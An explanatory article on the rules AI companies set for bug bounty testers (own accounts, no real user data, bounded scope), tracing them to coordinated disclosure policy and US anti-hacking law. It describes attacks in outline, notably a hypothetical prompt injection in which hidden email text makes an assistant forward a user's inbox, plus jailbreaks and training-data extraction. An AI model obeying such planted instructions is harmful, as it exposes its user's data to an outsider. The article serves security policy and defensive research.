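# Rules for testing AI products in bug bounty programs: own accounts, no real user data, bounded scope

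## What bug bounty programs are and what the three rules say

A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outside researchers who find security flaws in its products and report them under its rules. Google has run one continuously since November 2010, before today's AI products existed. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic now all invite outside researchers to attack their chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (systems that act through tools such as a browser or email). Three rules recur in similar form across companies. Researchers must use their own accounts, leave other people's data alone, and test only the systems the company has opened to testing.

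Researchers look for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a system's design, code or setup that let someone do something the system should prevent. Google's working test is whether a design or implementation issue "substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of user data". Confidentiality means that people can't read data they shouldn't, and integrity means that they can't change it without permission. For example, a site has a vulnerability if a customer can see another customer's invoice by editing a number in the web address. A chatbot that gets a date wrong has a defect but not a vulnerability, because the error gives nobody access to anything.

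Companies can also accept reports without offering money. A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) is a published statement of what outsiders may test, how to report and what they can expect, with or without payment. OpenAI uses its policy to explain how to request authorization, which types of testing it allows and how to communicate securely, and refers researchers to its bounty program for the detailed rules of participation. Anthropic (2026) kept a VDP separate from its bounty until May 2026, then closed it to new reports and directed everyone to the bounty.

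### Who takes part

The researcher may be a professional, a student or a hobbyist. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, anyone aged 14 or over can take part, but minors need a parent's permission and employees need their employer's. The company running the program writes the rules, checks whether the reported flaw is real, fixes it and decides what to pay, usually at its sole discretion.

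A hosting platform, a business that handles incoming reports for many companies, often sits between the two. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd and Anthropic uses HackerOne, while Google and Microsoft receive reports through their own portals. The arrangement also affects the users whose data the product holds. They have no say in it, but a careless test can expose their data.

The sums are large enough to attract skilled people. Google paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers across all its programs in 2025, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. (VRP, for vulnerability reward program, is Google's name for a bug bounty.)

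### When the main AI programs opened

OpenAI opened its security program on April 11, 2023, offering rewards from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023). By March 2026 it had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. OpenAI has since raised the base reward for critical flaws in core products to as much as $30,000, and exceptional critical findings can earn up to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

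Microsoft launched its AI bounty on October 12, 2023, and renamed it in February 2025. The *Copilot Bounty Program* now covers the Copilot assistant on the web, in the Edge browser, in Windows, in phone apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram.

On October 26, 2023, two weeks after Microsoft's launch, Google (2023) published criteria for AI bugs within its existing program. Google received over 140 reports on generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, described this rate as similar to that of Google's bounties in general. Google launched a dedicated AI program on October 6, 2025. By then, it had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related issues, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) in *How we're securing the AI frontier*.

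Anthropic began with an invitation-only program that paid for problems in how its models behave. It was the last to open a public security bounty, which it did in May 2026 for flaws in infrastructure and code. OpenAI, which already had a security program, expanded toward model behavior on March 25, 2026, when it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The two OpenAI programs run alongside each other, and staff can move a report from one to the other.

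### The parts of an AI product and the data in each

For a tester, a chatbot has at least four parts, each holding different people's data.

**The model** is the trained network that turns input into output. It can retain passages of its training material word for word, although it keeps no customer records. Certain prompts can extract these passages, which leaks any private information they contain. Google accepts reports of extracted training data only if the data is sensitive and non-public. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are also a trade secret.

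**The application** is everything the company has built around the model: the website, phone app, login, billing, and the programming interface (API) that other software uses to call the model. It holds names, email addresses, payment details, access keys and uploaded files. Most of the flaws that can occur here have little to do with AI. Twelve of the fourteen kinds of vulnerability in Microsoft's reward table for Copilot, including faulty authentication and code injection, could appear in the table for any online service.

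**Stored conversations and memory** are the chats a service keeps so that a user can return to them, and the notes an assistant carries from one chat to the next. This is probably the most personal material in the product, since people paste in contracts, medical questions and unfinished work. Each Copilot conversation has an identifier, which Microsoft wants researchers to include in their reports. If a service checked only an identifier like this and not who was asking, anyone who obtained the identifier could read the chat.

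**Connected tools** let the assistant act in a browser, mailbox, calendar or code repository and reach the data stored there with the user's own permissions. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex, Operator and Connectors among the OpenAI products that act for the user or access data as the user. Google's AI program covers Gmail, Drive and Calendar, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A mailbox also holds messages from other people, so even a researcher's everyday account contains other people's data.

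When an AI product connects to outside tools, it can be unclear whose product is being tested. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. In controlled experiments, they bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. The researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. Developers had fixed the five flaws that the firm made public, but had yet to fix many of those it disclosed privately. Because the faulty software came from companies other than Anthropic, Anthropic's permission alone would not have covered this work.

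### Security flaws, jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often use these terms loosely, and the programs treat them very differently. Take an imaginary assistant that reads and answers its user's email.

- A conventional security flaw: someone alters a request to the server and receives a draft from a stranger's account. The fault lies in the code that checks permissions, and the model need not be involved at all.
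- A jailbreak: the user words a request so cleverly that the assistant writes instructions for a weapon, which its safeguards should have blocked. The user sees forbidden content, but no other account is touched.
- A prompt injection: an outsider sends the user an email with hidden text telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox. The assistant reads the email, takes the text for an instruction and obeys. The user has done nothing wrong and loses the data.

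Security bounties generally exclude jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox gave Google's reasons: a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, there may be infinitely many jailbreaks, and it is hard to tell whether two are the same, which matters because only the first reporter earns the reward. In its security policy, OpenAI similarly argues that model safety problems are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly. Neither company treats jailbreaks as harmless. OpenAI has a separate form for reporting them, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards across many questions.

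Whether a prompt injection report earns a bounty usually depends on who is harmed. Microsoft normally pays nothing for an injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. OpenAI's Safety program requires that the attacker's text hijack a victim's agent in at least half of attempts and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Google's 2023 criteria accepted injections that change a victim's account, but Infosecurity Magazine reported in 2025 that its dedicated AI program excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks. That program still pays for "rogue actions" and the theft of sensitive data, both of which a successful injection can cause. The most likely reading is that Google now pays for the harm an injection causes rather than for the injection itself. Researchers do better to begin a report with what happened to the victim than with the term "prompt injection".

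Some problems involve no broken code. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Unlike a vulnerability, which needs a repair, an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself, so the company keeps the feature and adds protections against misuse at scale.

### The three rules

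OpenAI's security program has ten rules of engagement, the part of a policy that governs conduct during a test. These three set the limits of the test itself:

- **Own accounts:** "Interact only with your own accounts, unless authorized by OpenAI."
- **Other people's data:** "Do not access, modify, or use data belonging to others, including confidential OpenAI data."
- **Scope:** "Test only in-scope systems and respect out-of-scope systems."

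This wording dates from July 2024. The rules were still in force in March 2026, when SecurityWeek reported that the new Safety program follows the same rules as the security program, with several additions. The Safety program makes the own-accounts rule more specific by requiring that any account used as the victim in a test be a test account the researcher owns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Companies revise these texts often. Microsoft, for example, last updated its bounty terms on November 20, 2026. A researcher should therefore read the live policy before each test, because safe harbor, the company's promise not to take legal action, depends on following it.

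The own-accounts rule bars researchers from logging in to, attacking or altering an account that belongs to someone else. OpenAI makes an exception for accounts it has authorized, so on a strict reading a friend's consent is not enough. Many tests are still possible because one person can hold several accounts. To check whether ChatGPT keeps one customer's conversations hidden from another, a researcher can open two accounts, save an invented conversation in one and try to read it from the other. Trying to read a stranger's conversation breaks the rule, even if the only aim is to confirm the flaw.

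The rule against accessing other people's data covers cases that the own-accounts rule misses. A researcher signed in to their own account might request their own file and, because of a server fault, receive part of someone else's. OpenAI tells researchers in this situation to stop testing, submit a report immediately and delete all copies of the data. They may not repeat the request to see how much more data they can get, but they may still work with their own data or invented records. Microsoft set the same limit in the 2024 rules for its AI bounty. It encouraged researchers to create a few test accounts to prove that one account could reach another's data, but prohibited them from using those accounts to reach data that was not their own.

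A program's scope is the set of systems, kinds of flaw and test methods it authorizes. A system outside the scope is off limits even if an in-scope product connects to it. Say a researcher links ChatGPT to a calendar run by another company. They can plant a malicious entry in their own test calendar to see whether ChatGPT obeys it, as long as they follow the calendar company's terms of service. But they cannot probe that company's servers under OpenAI's program, because OpenAI has no right to authorize it. For Google-branded services that vendors or partners operate, Google likewise says it cannot authorize tests on the owners' behalf.

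The other companies' versions differ in detail. Google tells researchers to "only ever target your own accounts" and never to attempt to access anyone else's data. Anthropic prohibits attacks that would compromise the security or confidentiality of any account but the researcher's own. It explicitly allows for inadvertent access to data, which the researcher must then report. Microsoft's general testing rules are looser in that they let a tester work on systems and data that belong to someone else if the owner has given explicit permission. A business can therefore hire a consultant to test its tenant, the separate space it occupies in Microsoft's cloud.

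## Why the rules follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure

The three rules are older than today's AI products. Security researchers and software companies argued for decades over how to handle newly found flaws, and most settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the researcher tells the affected company first and the two agree when to publish. Governments later wrote model policies for organizations that wanted to receive such reports, and the AI companies' rules closely resemble those policies.

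### From secrecy to coordination

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw usually told only the vendor (the company that made the product). From 1988 they could also report it to CERT, a clearinghouse at Carnegie Mellon University now called the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC. CERT checked each report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was ready. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that vendors had no reason to hurry because CERT waited for a fix. Many flaws stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

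Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing every detail to everyone at once, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. A 1999 USENIX article gives their two objections to quiet reporting. First, attackers may find the flaw before the honest reporter does, and sometimes hold a working exploit for months before the vendor learns of the flaw. Second, exploits had repeatedly surfaced between the report and the patch. Microsoft's Scott Culp replied in October 2001 that publication amounted to "information anarchy". He pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs that attackers had written after researchers showed how the underlying flaws worked.

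Schneier thought advocates of secrecy and advocates of publication were both trying to shrink the "window of exposure". If you plot the danger from a flaw over time, the window is the area under the curve. Danger grows as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes a tool that unskilled attackers can use, and falls after the patch, though never to zero because many people don't install it. Secrecy keeps the curve low by limiting who knows about the flaw, while publication shortens it by pushing the vendor to act. Schneier favored publication after a few weeks' warning to the vendor.

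That compromise became normal practice under the name "responsible disclosure". Schneier later argued in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* that it works only while researchers can still threaten to publish. Without that threat, vendors can go back to ignoring reports.

The term "responsible disclosure" caused trouble because most vendors took it to mean telling nobody else until the patch was out. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced "responsible" with "coordinated" and made one substantive change, allowing the researcher and vendor to publish details before a patch exists if attacks begin. CERT/CC also finds "responsible" too vague. In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, it states that the goal is a fix for users and that informing only the vendor may not achieve this.

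CVD now has two main reference texts. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes a process in which people who know of a flaw repeatedly ask what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. CERT/CC offers it as a record of what has worked and says it is "not a standard". The formal standard is ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), which gives vendors guidance on receiving reports and informing users about fixes. ISO confirmed it in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

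Both texts deal mainly with what happens after somebody finds a flaw. This covers most of the problem for software that runs on the researcher's own computer, because searching for flaws there endangers nobody else. An online service keeps everyone's data on shared servers, so a careless search can hurt people before there is anything to report. Rules about conduct during the test are meant to prevent this harm.

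### The Justice Department's 2017 framework

*A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017), by the US Department of Justice's Cybersecurity Unit, describes what an organization should decide before inviting strangers to test its systems. The advice has no legal force. It is meant to help organizations write a policy clear enough that research following it is unlikely to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Its four steps are to design the program, plan how to run it, draft the policy and publish it.

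In the design step, the department tells organizations to first choose which systems to include, considering how sensitive the data is, what safeguards (such as encryption) already protect it, whether they can separate the sensitive parts from the rest, and whether laws or contracts restrict disclosure. But if a company excluded stored chatbot conversations because they are so personal, no outsider could check whether one customer can read another's chats, which is probably the flaw users would most want found.

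An organization can get around this by opening the system to testing while restricting what researchers do with the data inside it. The department gives three options:

- Forbid researchers to save, store, transfer or further access sensitive information after they first come across it.
- Let them view only as much as they need to identify the flaw, and keep none of it.
- Let them use what they obtain only for work directly related to reporting flaws.

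Suppose a server fault exposes one page of a stranger's chat to a researcher. Under the strictest option, they close the page and describe what happened. Under the middle one, they can read enough to confirm that the chat belongs to someone else. The loosest option limits only how they use the page, so they could keep it as evidence for the report. OpenAI's instruction to stop, report and delete all copies is closest to the strictest option. It also resembles the department's separate suggestion that researchers promptly return sensitive data they obtained by accident and keep no copies.

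A ban on saving data makes it harder to prove a vulnerability. The department suggests accepting a written description or a screenshot instead, although a screenshot of a stranger's chat is still a copy of that chat.

The department then considers third parties such as cloud storage providers. A company that rents storage keeps its data on the provider's servers, possibly next to other customers' data. Without an agreement with the provider, the company may have no authority to let researchers test those servers. In that case, it must get additional permission or leave the servers out of scope. Google leaves out services that its partners operate, saying it cannot authorize tests of them.

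In the planning step, before launch, the organization decides how to treat people who break the rules. The department separates accidental, good-faith violations from intentional, malicious ones. It suggests that the organization might promise in its policy not to sue or complain to the police over accidental violations. Without a decision in advance, a researcher can't predict the company's reaction and has a reason to hide a mistake. If the researcher hides it, the company never learns that someone saw its customers' data. Anthropic's provision for inadvertent access is a decision of this kind. The department also wants the organization to name a contact who can say with authority what the program allows.

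In the last two steps, the organization should write a policy that describes permitted and forbidden conduct in plain words, explains how to recognize off-limits information, and identifies the systems in scope as specifically as possible. It should then display the policy prominently on its website.

### The stop-and-notify clause

The US government later required its own agencies to have such policies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the directive, *Develop and Publish a Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2020), and supplied a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* for agencies to adapt. Under the template, which CISA wrote to align with the Justice Department's framework, researchers must stop testing once they have established that a flaw exists or encounter any sensitive data, whichever comes first. They must then notify the agency immediately and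 show the data to nobody else.

The clause doesn't let researchers decide how much data to access. Someone who has just found a way into a database may honestly believe that ten more records would make a stronger report, but the clause requires them to stop at the first. CISA also tells researchers not to take data out of the system, keep access to it or use it to reach other systems.

CISA turned the Justice Department's advice about third parties into a requirement. An agency may list a system run by an outside vendor as in scope only after confirming that the vendor allows testing. Any service the policy does not expressly name, including a connected service, is off limits.

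Unlike these two texts, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* includes the rule about using one's own accounts. The templates are a collection of clauses for organizations to pick from and edit. CERT/CC says that researchers "should" test only against test accounts they own, or with the account holder's explicit permission, but that they "must" stop when they encounter sensitive data and stay away from unlisted services.

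### The joint guide of July 2026

CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is the newest of the official texts. CISA published it on July 15 with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Japanese coordination center JPCERT/CC, and the national cyber security centres of the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It is for software manufacturers and online service providers, so it covers AI companies, but it never mentions AI. In announcing it, the NSA (2026) said only that CVD practices should adapt to emerging technologies.

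The agencies want companies to set the widest scope possible and let researchers use a wide range of methods that imitate real attacks. They argue that researchers should not be bound by arbitrary limits, such as a short list of permitted network addresses, because those limits do not restrain criminals.

This freedom covers where and how researchers look, but once they find a flaw, they may exploit it only as far as needed to confirm that it exists. The agencies suggest prohibiting researchers from using malware, changing the system, or copying, editing or deleting data. They also suggest prohibiting repeated access, sharing access with others, guessing passwords by brute force, overloading the service and deceiving staff.

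The agencies' sample safe harbor wording repeats CISA's earlier template almost exactly. If a researcher makes a good-faith effort to comply with the policy, the company will "consider your research to be authorized", work with the researcher to resolve the issue quickly, and neither recommend nor pursue legal action. The good-faith standard leaves room for mistakes. If a third party takes legal action over research that followed the policy, the company will make its authorization known. The agencies advise each company to have its lawyers adapt the text to local law.

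They also advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements and against silent fixes, where a company repairs a flaw without telling its customers. Companies that use an outside platform or coordinator should check that its terms don't impose such an agreement. This advice protects the bargain that Schneier described, because a researcher who has signed away the right to publish can no longer put pressure on a slow vendor.

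The remaining advice concerns the running of the program:

- Open it to everyone regardless of nationality or age, apart from people under sanctions. (Microsoft's minimum age of 14 for bounties is narrower than this.)
- Consider accepting anonymous reports, and acknowledge each report within a set time, such as two or three business days.
- After fixing a flaw, look for others of the same class.
- Publish advisories where customers can read them without logging in.
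- Avoid undue delay before publication, because attackers may find the flaw independently.
- Consider public recognition or bounties as an incentive.

### How the AI rules match these texts

| AI rule | Closest earlier text | How the AI version differs |
|---|---|---|
| Use only your own accounts | CERT/CC templates: own test accounts, or the account holder's explicit permission | OpenAI and Google make it a firm rule with no exception for a consenting account holder. Microsoft's general testing rules keep the exception. |
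| Leave other people's data alone | Department of Justice framework: three ways to restrict access. CISA template: stop at sensitive data and notify. | OpenAI combines stopping, reporting and deleting in one instruction. |
| Test only what is in scope | Department of Justice framework: leave out third-party systems or get permission. CISA template: anything not listed is excluded. | Security bounties generally also exclude jailbreaks, a kind of flaw rather than a system. |

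Bounty rules resemble the official disclosure texts probably because those texts recorded working practice as much as they shaped it. Google opened its bounty in 2010, seven years before the Justice Department's framework, and CISA built its template partly from policies already in use at the Defense Department and the General Services Administration.

### Do the reasons for the rules hold up?

**A company can authorize access only to what it controls.** This is a strong argument for the scope rule, since permission to test ChatGPT does not extend to a calendar that another company runs. It is a weaker argument for the own-accounts rule, because the company runs the servers that hold all its users' accounts. The company may still lack the right to expose those users' data, which it often has a legal duty to protect, but this objection is much weaker when the account holder agrees to the test.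 OpenAI's stricter wording probably has a practical purpose. A company can see from its records which accounts a researcher registered, but it can't easily check whether a friend consented.

Nor does the argument justify every limit on scope. Companies also exclude systems that they own outright, and they need other reasons for that.

Conduct separates a tester from a thief, since both may send the same request to the same server and the server's records don't show why. Rules let a well-meaning researcher show good faith in ways a company can check, such as using registered test accounts, stopping early and reporting promptly. CERT/CC's *Principles of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes a presumption of benevolence, which holds that someone who takes the trouble to report a flaw most likely wants to reduce the risk. That is a sensible starting point, though a thief could also follow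 the rules until they found a valuable flaw and then say nothing. The rules therefore help a company judge the people who come forward, but they don't keep thieves out.

**A tester who reads private data causes the harm the program exists to prevent.** When a stranger reads someone's medical questions, that person loses privacy even if the stranger means well. One objection is that a researcher glancing at one record does much less damage than a flaw that stays open because nobody could prove it. The official texts partly allow for this. The Justice Department would let an organization permit as much viewing as identification requires, and CERT/CC allows access to content when proving the flaw requires it.

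Test accounts mostly answer this objection, because a researcher can use two of them and some invented data to prove the same flaw without harming anyone. The objection still applies when no substitute exists. An outside researcher usually can't plant a private record in a model's training data and wait for the company to train on it. But Google's criteria require the extracted data to be sensitive and non-public, so a successful report has to involve some of the information that researchers should avoid.

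### Where the analogy strains

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure developed around flaws in ordinary code. Such a flaw usually behaves the same way every time and can be fixed by a programmer, and somebody is clearly responsible for the fix. Each of these assumptions can fail for AI systems. *Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) argues that attempts to reuse existing reporting methods for AI security are "doomed to fail".

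They begin by arguing that a flaw in ordinary code sits in a particular place, whereas an attack on a model may succeed with one query and fail with the next, and there may be hundreds of ways to construct it. This makes some of the inherited rules awkward to follow. Under CISA's template, researchers must stop once they have established that a flaw exists, but one successful prompt injection may be luck. OpenAI's Safety program requires the attack to work at least half the time, which researchers can show only by repeating it. The July 2026 guide lists repeated access among the acts a company might prohibit. Repetition on a researcher's own test accounts exposes nobody's data, so an AI company can allow it there and still require researchers to stop immediately when real data appears.

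The period between report and publication gives the vendor time to fix the flaw, but an AI company may have no complete fix. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly and can make the system perform worse. Bieringer and colleagues call responsible disclosure for AI an open question. They propose that organizations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that developers can harden the next round of systems against many attacks at once. Even Schneier, who generally favored publication, opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems. Such flaws were an exception in 2001 but may be common in AI models.

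Some flaws also affect many companies at once. For example, CERT/CC published a warning that deliberately misleading inputs can fool any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, a standard training method. It had no single vendor to notify. The inventors of the method couldn't repair other people's products, and CERT/CC had no easy way to tell which products used it.

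The same thing happens when one jailbreak works on several companies' chatbots. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that organizations do not by default pass reports on to others, so the researcher has to notify each affected company separately. The forms range from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI. Before reporting the flaw, a researcher who wants to test the attack on other companies' models needs permission from each company, since none can authorize tests on another's model.

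CVD has already been used for some shared flaws, however, because many products reuse the same ordinary code. ISO describes coordination as especially important when a flaw affects several vendors. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several organizations. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the form connects to the platform CERT/CC already uses for software flaws, and CERT/CC staff can then arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The obstacle looks more like missing infrastructure than a fault in CVD.

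### The reply that a leak is a leak

Defenders of the analogy can answer that an attack's result matters more than its mechanism. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes this view by comparing an attack that slips a command into a database query with a prompt injection. If both expose the same customer's records, both are vulnerabilities, and the customer has no reason to care which one was used.

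Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, and the policies largely fit this view. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. Among those, all nine policies that addressed improper access to data accepted reports of it, while only three of the eleven that addressed jailbreaks did. When vendors gave reasons for excluding AI flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said the model was behaving as expected, but only five cited poor reproducibility and two said a patch was impossible. The numbers are small, and vendors have an interest in excluding whatever is expensive to fix. Still, most of them seem to judge AI flaws as they judge older ones, by whether anyone's security suffered.

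The reply is convincing for the three rules. These rules govern what a researcher does to other people during a test, and a stranger's chat is equally private whether it leaks through a faulty permission check or a manipulated model. The objections from Bieringer and colleagues mainly concern describing the flaw, repairing it and deciding when to publish, all of which happen after the test. A company can accept nearly all of these objections and keep the three rules unchanged.

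Jailbreaks fit the reply less well, because typically no data leaks and no other user is involved. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account has complied with the own-accounts and data rules, so those rules give little guidance on the real danger, which is the content the chatbot produces. Some officials still think disclosure programs can help. In September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post with the National Cyber Security Centre, considered how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies thought bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce the risk from bypassed safeguards, much as disclosure programs make ordinary software safer.

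The mechanism also matters to whoever has to fix the problem. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of a stolen model. A thief can copy the model's file or query the model enough times to train an imitation on its answers. Practitioners tend to treat both as the same loss. But restricting access to the file doesn't prevent theft through queries, so a company that learns only that its model leaked can't tell which defense it needs.

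## What legal protection a researcher gets, and on what conditions

A researcher who gets into a company's servers without permission may be committing a crime, even with good reasons. A bounty policy can give that permission, but companies differ in how much they promise, and no company can make promises on behalf of prosecutors or other companies.

Before a test, a researcher should save a dated copy of the policy and check it for these points:

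- Does the company call the research authorized, or only promise not to sue?
- Does the promise cover this kind of flaw? Many policies cover security flaws and leave out jailbreaks.
- Who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith?
- Does the company waive any terms of service that the test would break?
- Will the test touch a system that belongs to someone else?
- Which countries' laws apply, given where the researcher and the servers are?

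If the policy doesn't settle a point, the researcher should ask in writing and wait for the answer. Anthropic provides an address for such questions, and under HackerOne's standard text, researchers should ask before doing anything borderline. Permission given after the test may offer little protection under US law.

### What the US anti-hacking law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization or in excess of it. In practice, almost any machine on the internet counts as a protected computer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the Act is both criminal and civil, so the government can prosecute and a victim who suffers certain kinds of damage can sue. If one of them promises not to take action against a researcher, the other is still free to do so.

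Courts disagreed for years about what it means to exceed authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, until the Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). People who may use a computer exceed their access if they take information from areas closed to them, such as certain files, folders or databases, but not if they use information they are allowed to see for a bad purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court also treated scraping publicly available data as outside the Act.

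For a chatbot, the own-accounts rule roughly matches the legal limit on access. A researcher who reads a stranger's stored conversations through a faulty permission check has entered an area their access did not cover. Someone who jailbreaks the chatbot from their own account is using a model they are allowed to use, but for a purpose the company forbids, and after *Van Buren* that is hard to describe as exceeding access.

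A lawsuit is still possible. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI developers could use the CFAA to sue researchers who access models in unintended ways, although they acknowledged that the legal analysis is complicated. They cited OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by the New York Times, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

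### The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy

On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. Under *9-48.000*, the CFAA section of the department's manual for prosecutors, they should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research.

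The definition requires the researcher to access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of product or its users. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not meet the definition, even if they call it research.

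The department also limits the cases it will bring for exceeding authorized access. Code or configuration must divide the computer into areas, such as separate user accounts, and the defendant must have entered a closed area knowing the facts that made the access unauthorized. A restriction set only by contract is not enough, with a narrow exception for agreements that close an area completely.

One of the department's examples resembles a bounty program's own-account rule. Prosecutors may still charge a person who is allowed to use only their own account on a web service but accesses someone else's. This applies even to a bug hunter who gets in because a protection failed, since the department does not require the protective technology to have worked.

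The knowledge requirement protects people who access data by accident. A researcher who requests their own file and receives a stranger's did not know this would happen, but they do know if they repeat the request to see more.

The department will not bring charges solely because someone broke a public website's terms, such as by creating a fictional account on a hiring, housing or rental site. By the same reasoning, a researcher who opens a second chatbot account under an invented name might lose the account but should not face a federal charge. But once a researcher has received and understood a cease-and-desist letter explicitly withdrawing permission, the department treats any further access as unauthorized.

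#### Why AI safety research may fall outside it

The policy suits AI security research, such as testing whether a prompt injection can leak a victim's email, but it fits AI safety research less well. Suppose a researcher bypasses a chatbot's filter to find out whether it gives worse medical advice to people who write in dialect. The chatbot may be hurting people, but nobody has gained access to anything they shouldn't have, so it is doubtful that the researcher was testing a "security flaw or vulnerability". The definition mentions safety only in the part about how researchers use their results.

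HackerOne had pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. The company's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy had given security researchers a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

The gap in protection is probably smaller than it looks. Most tests of a model's behavior use only the researcher's own account. After *Van Buren*, such testing may not be a CFAA offense, and the Justice Department won't prosecute someone merely for breaching terms of service. Researchers face the most legal risk when they bypass a technical barrier for some purpose other than finding a security flaw, such as studying an unreleased version of a model.

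The department states that its policy is internal guidance and creates no legal rights, so even a researcher who fits the definition can't rely on it in court. Federal prosecutors follow the policy, but states have their own anti-hacking laws and prosecutors. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy also has no effect on civil suits. For protection against a suit by the company, the researcher needs the company's own promise not to sue.

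### Permission has to come first: United States v. Sullivan

In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. They found access keys and used them to download the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and other staff tracked the hackers down and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty program. Uber paid them $100,000, and they agreed to delete the data. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014, but nobody at Uber told the commission about the 2016 breach.

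A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing that investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. He argued on appeal that the agreement had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there had been no felony to conceal.

In *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, and rejected the argument that a later contract could authorize earlier access. The CFAA applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorization. Because the verb is in the present tense, a court must ask whether the person had permission at the moment of access, and the hackers had none. The Supreme Court refused Sullivan's petition in its *Order List* (2026) of June 29, so the ruling stands.

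*How a 'one-off' case could upend the CFAA* (Dinzeo, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Security Innovation Network, an industry group, had warned that the first version of the opinion, from that March, could discourage companies and ethical hackers from disclosing flaws. The amended opinion of November 12 argues the opposite. McKeown reasoned that if a company could grant permission retroactively, it could also withdraw it retroactively, and a researcher who had followed the rules could later face criminal liability. Extortionists could also steal data, demand a ransom and then insist that the company rewrite its bounty terms to excuse them.

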